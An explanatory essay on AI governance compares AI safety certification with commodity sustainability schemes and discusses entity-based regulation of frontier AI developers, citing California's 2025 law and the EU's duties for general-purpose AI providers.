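Customers can only reward safer AI if they can recognise it. In *Certification systems for machine learning* (2022), Kira Matus and Michael Veale argue that designers of AI certificates should learn from sustainability schemes such as those for commodities. Many people had looked to technical standards bodies instead. But manufacturers of wireless equipment have a built-in reason to follow technical standards, because a device that doesn't comply can't connect to others, whereas an AI system that doesn't meet a safety standard will usually still work well.

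Matus and Veale also point to properties that buyers can't observe even after using the product. A shopper can't tell from eating a biscuit whether its ingredients caused deforestation, and a company that uses a hiring system can't see how the developer collected the training data. Both industries also have long supply chains. In AI, one firm may supply the data, another the model and a third the finished product.

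The record of the commodity schemes suggests that an AI certificate should state whether it covers one service, one model or the whole company, though this is an inference and not a finding of Matus and Veale. If it covers one service, a provider could certify what it sells to hospitals and leave everything else unchanged, just as palm oil growers certified the plantations that had almost no forest left. A certificate for a model would apply to every customer of that model, but might cover only its trained behaviour and not the filters around it.

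In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Graeme Auld, Ashley Casovan and colleagues describe three paths for such standards. Companies can use private standards to fend off government regulation, work with governments to shape it, or try to set an example that others follow. They thought AI was mostly on the second path but expected private schemes to multiply for all three reasons.

The EU's code of practice fits the middle path fairly well, since independent experts wrote it with companies' involvement and the Commission then accepted it as a way to comply. More schemes would let providers choose between standards, which is dangerous because some standards are weaker than others. Indonesian palm oil, for example, can pass the national standard and still fail the EU's.

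### Rules for the company instead of the product

A government could avoid much of the problem by regulating the developer itself. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose rules that apply to a company because of its size or activities, such as spending more than a set amount on AI research and development. Many existing proposals apply instead to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or to particular uses such as hiring.

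Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a computing threshold goes out of date as training methods change, and that some of the most serious risks come from how a company works. A rule that applies to the company can cover a model it uses internally and never sells. The rule can also require protection against theft, which no single customer's contract is likely to secure for everyone.

California adopted part of this approach in a law signed in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers that both have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally.

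The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI are tied more to individual models. If a company keeps a model out of the EU entirely, it generally has no EU duties for that model, even if it sells a compliant one there. Meta used its Llama 3.2 licence to withhold particular models from Europeans. A duty on the company could cover the withheld model too, though a government might struggle to enforce it against a foreign developer with few sales in its territory.

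Company-wide rules for commodities had loopholes that could reappear in AI. A developer could put a risky project in a joint venture, as Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus did with frontier soy, or split into firms that each fall below the spending threshold. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue. The threshold would also miss a small firm that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by retraining published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best where dangerous abilities are expensive to develop.

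Such a rule could still allow developers to offer different services to different customers. Security firms could get Mythos while the public got Fable, as long as the developer assessed the risks of both. Unlike a product rule, this rule would prevent a developer from avoiding the assessment by selling the riskier version to customers who had not asked for an assessment.
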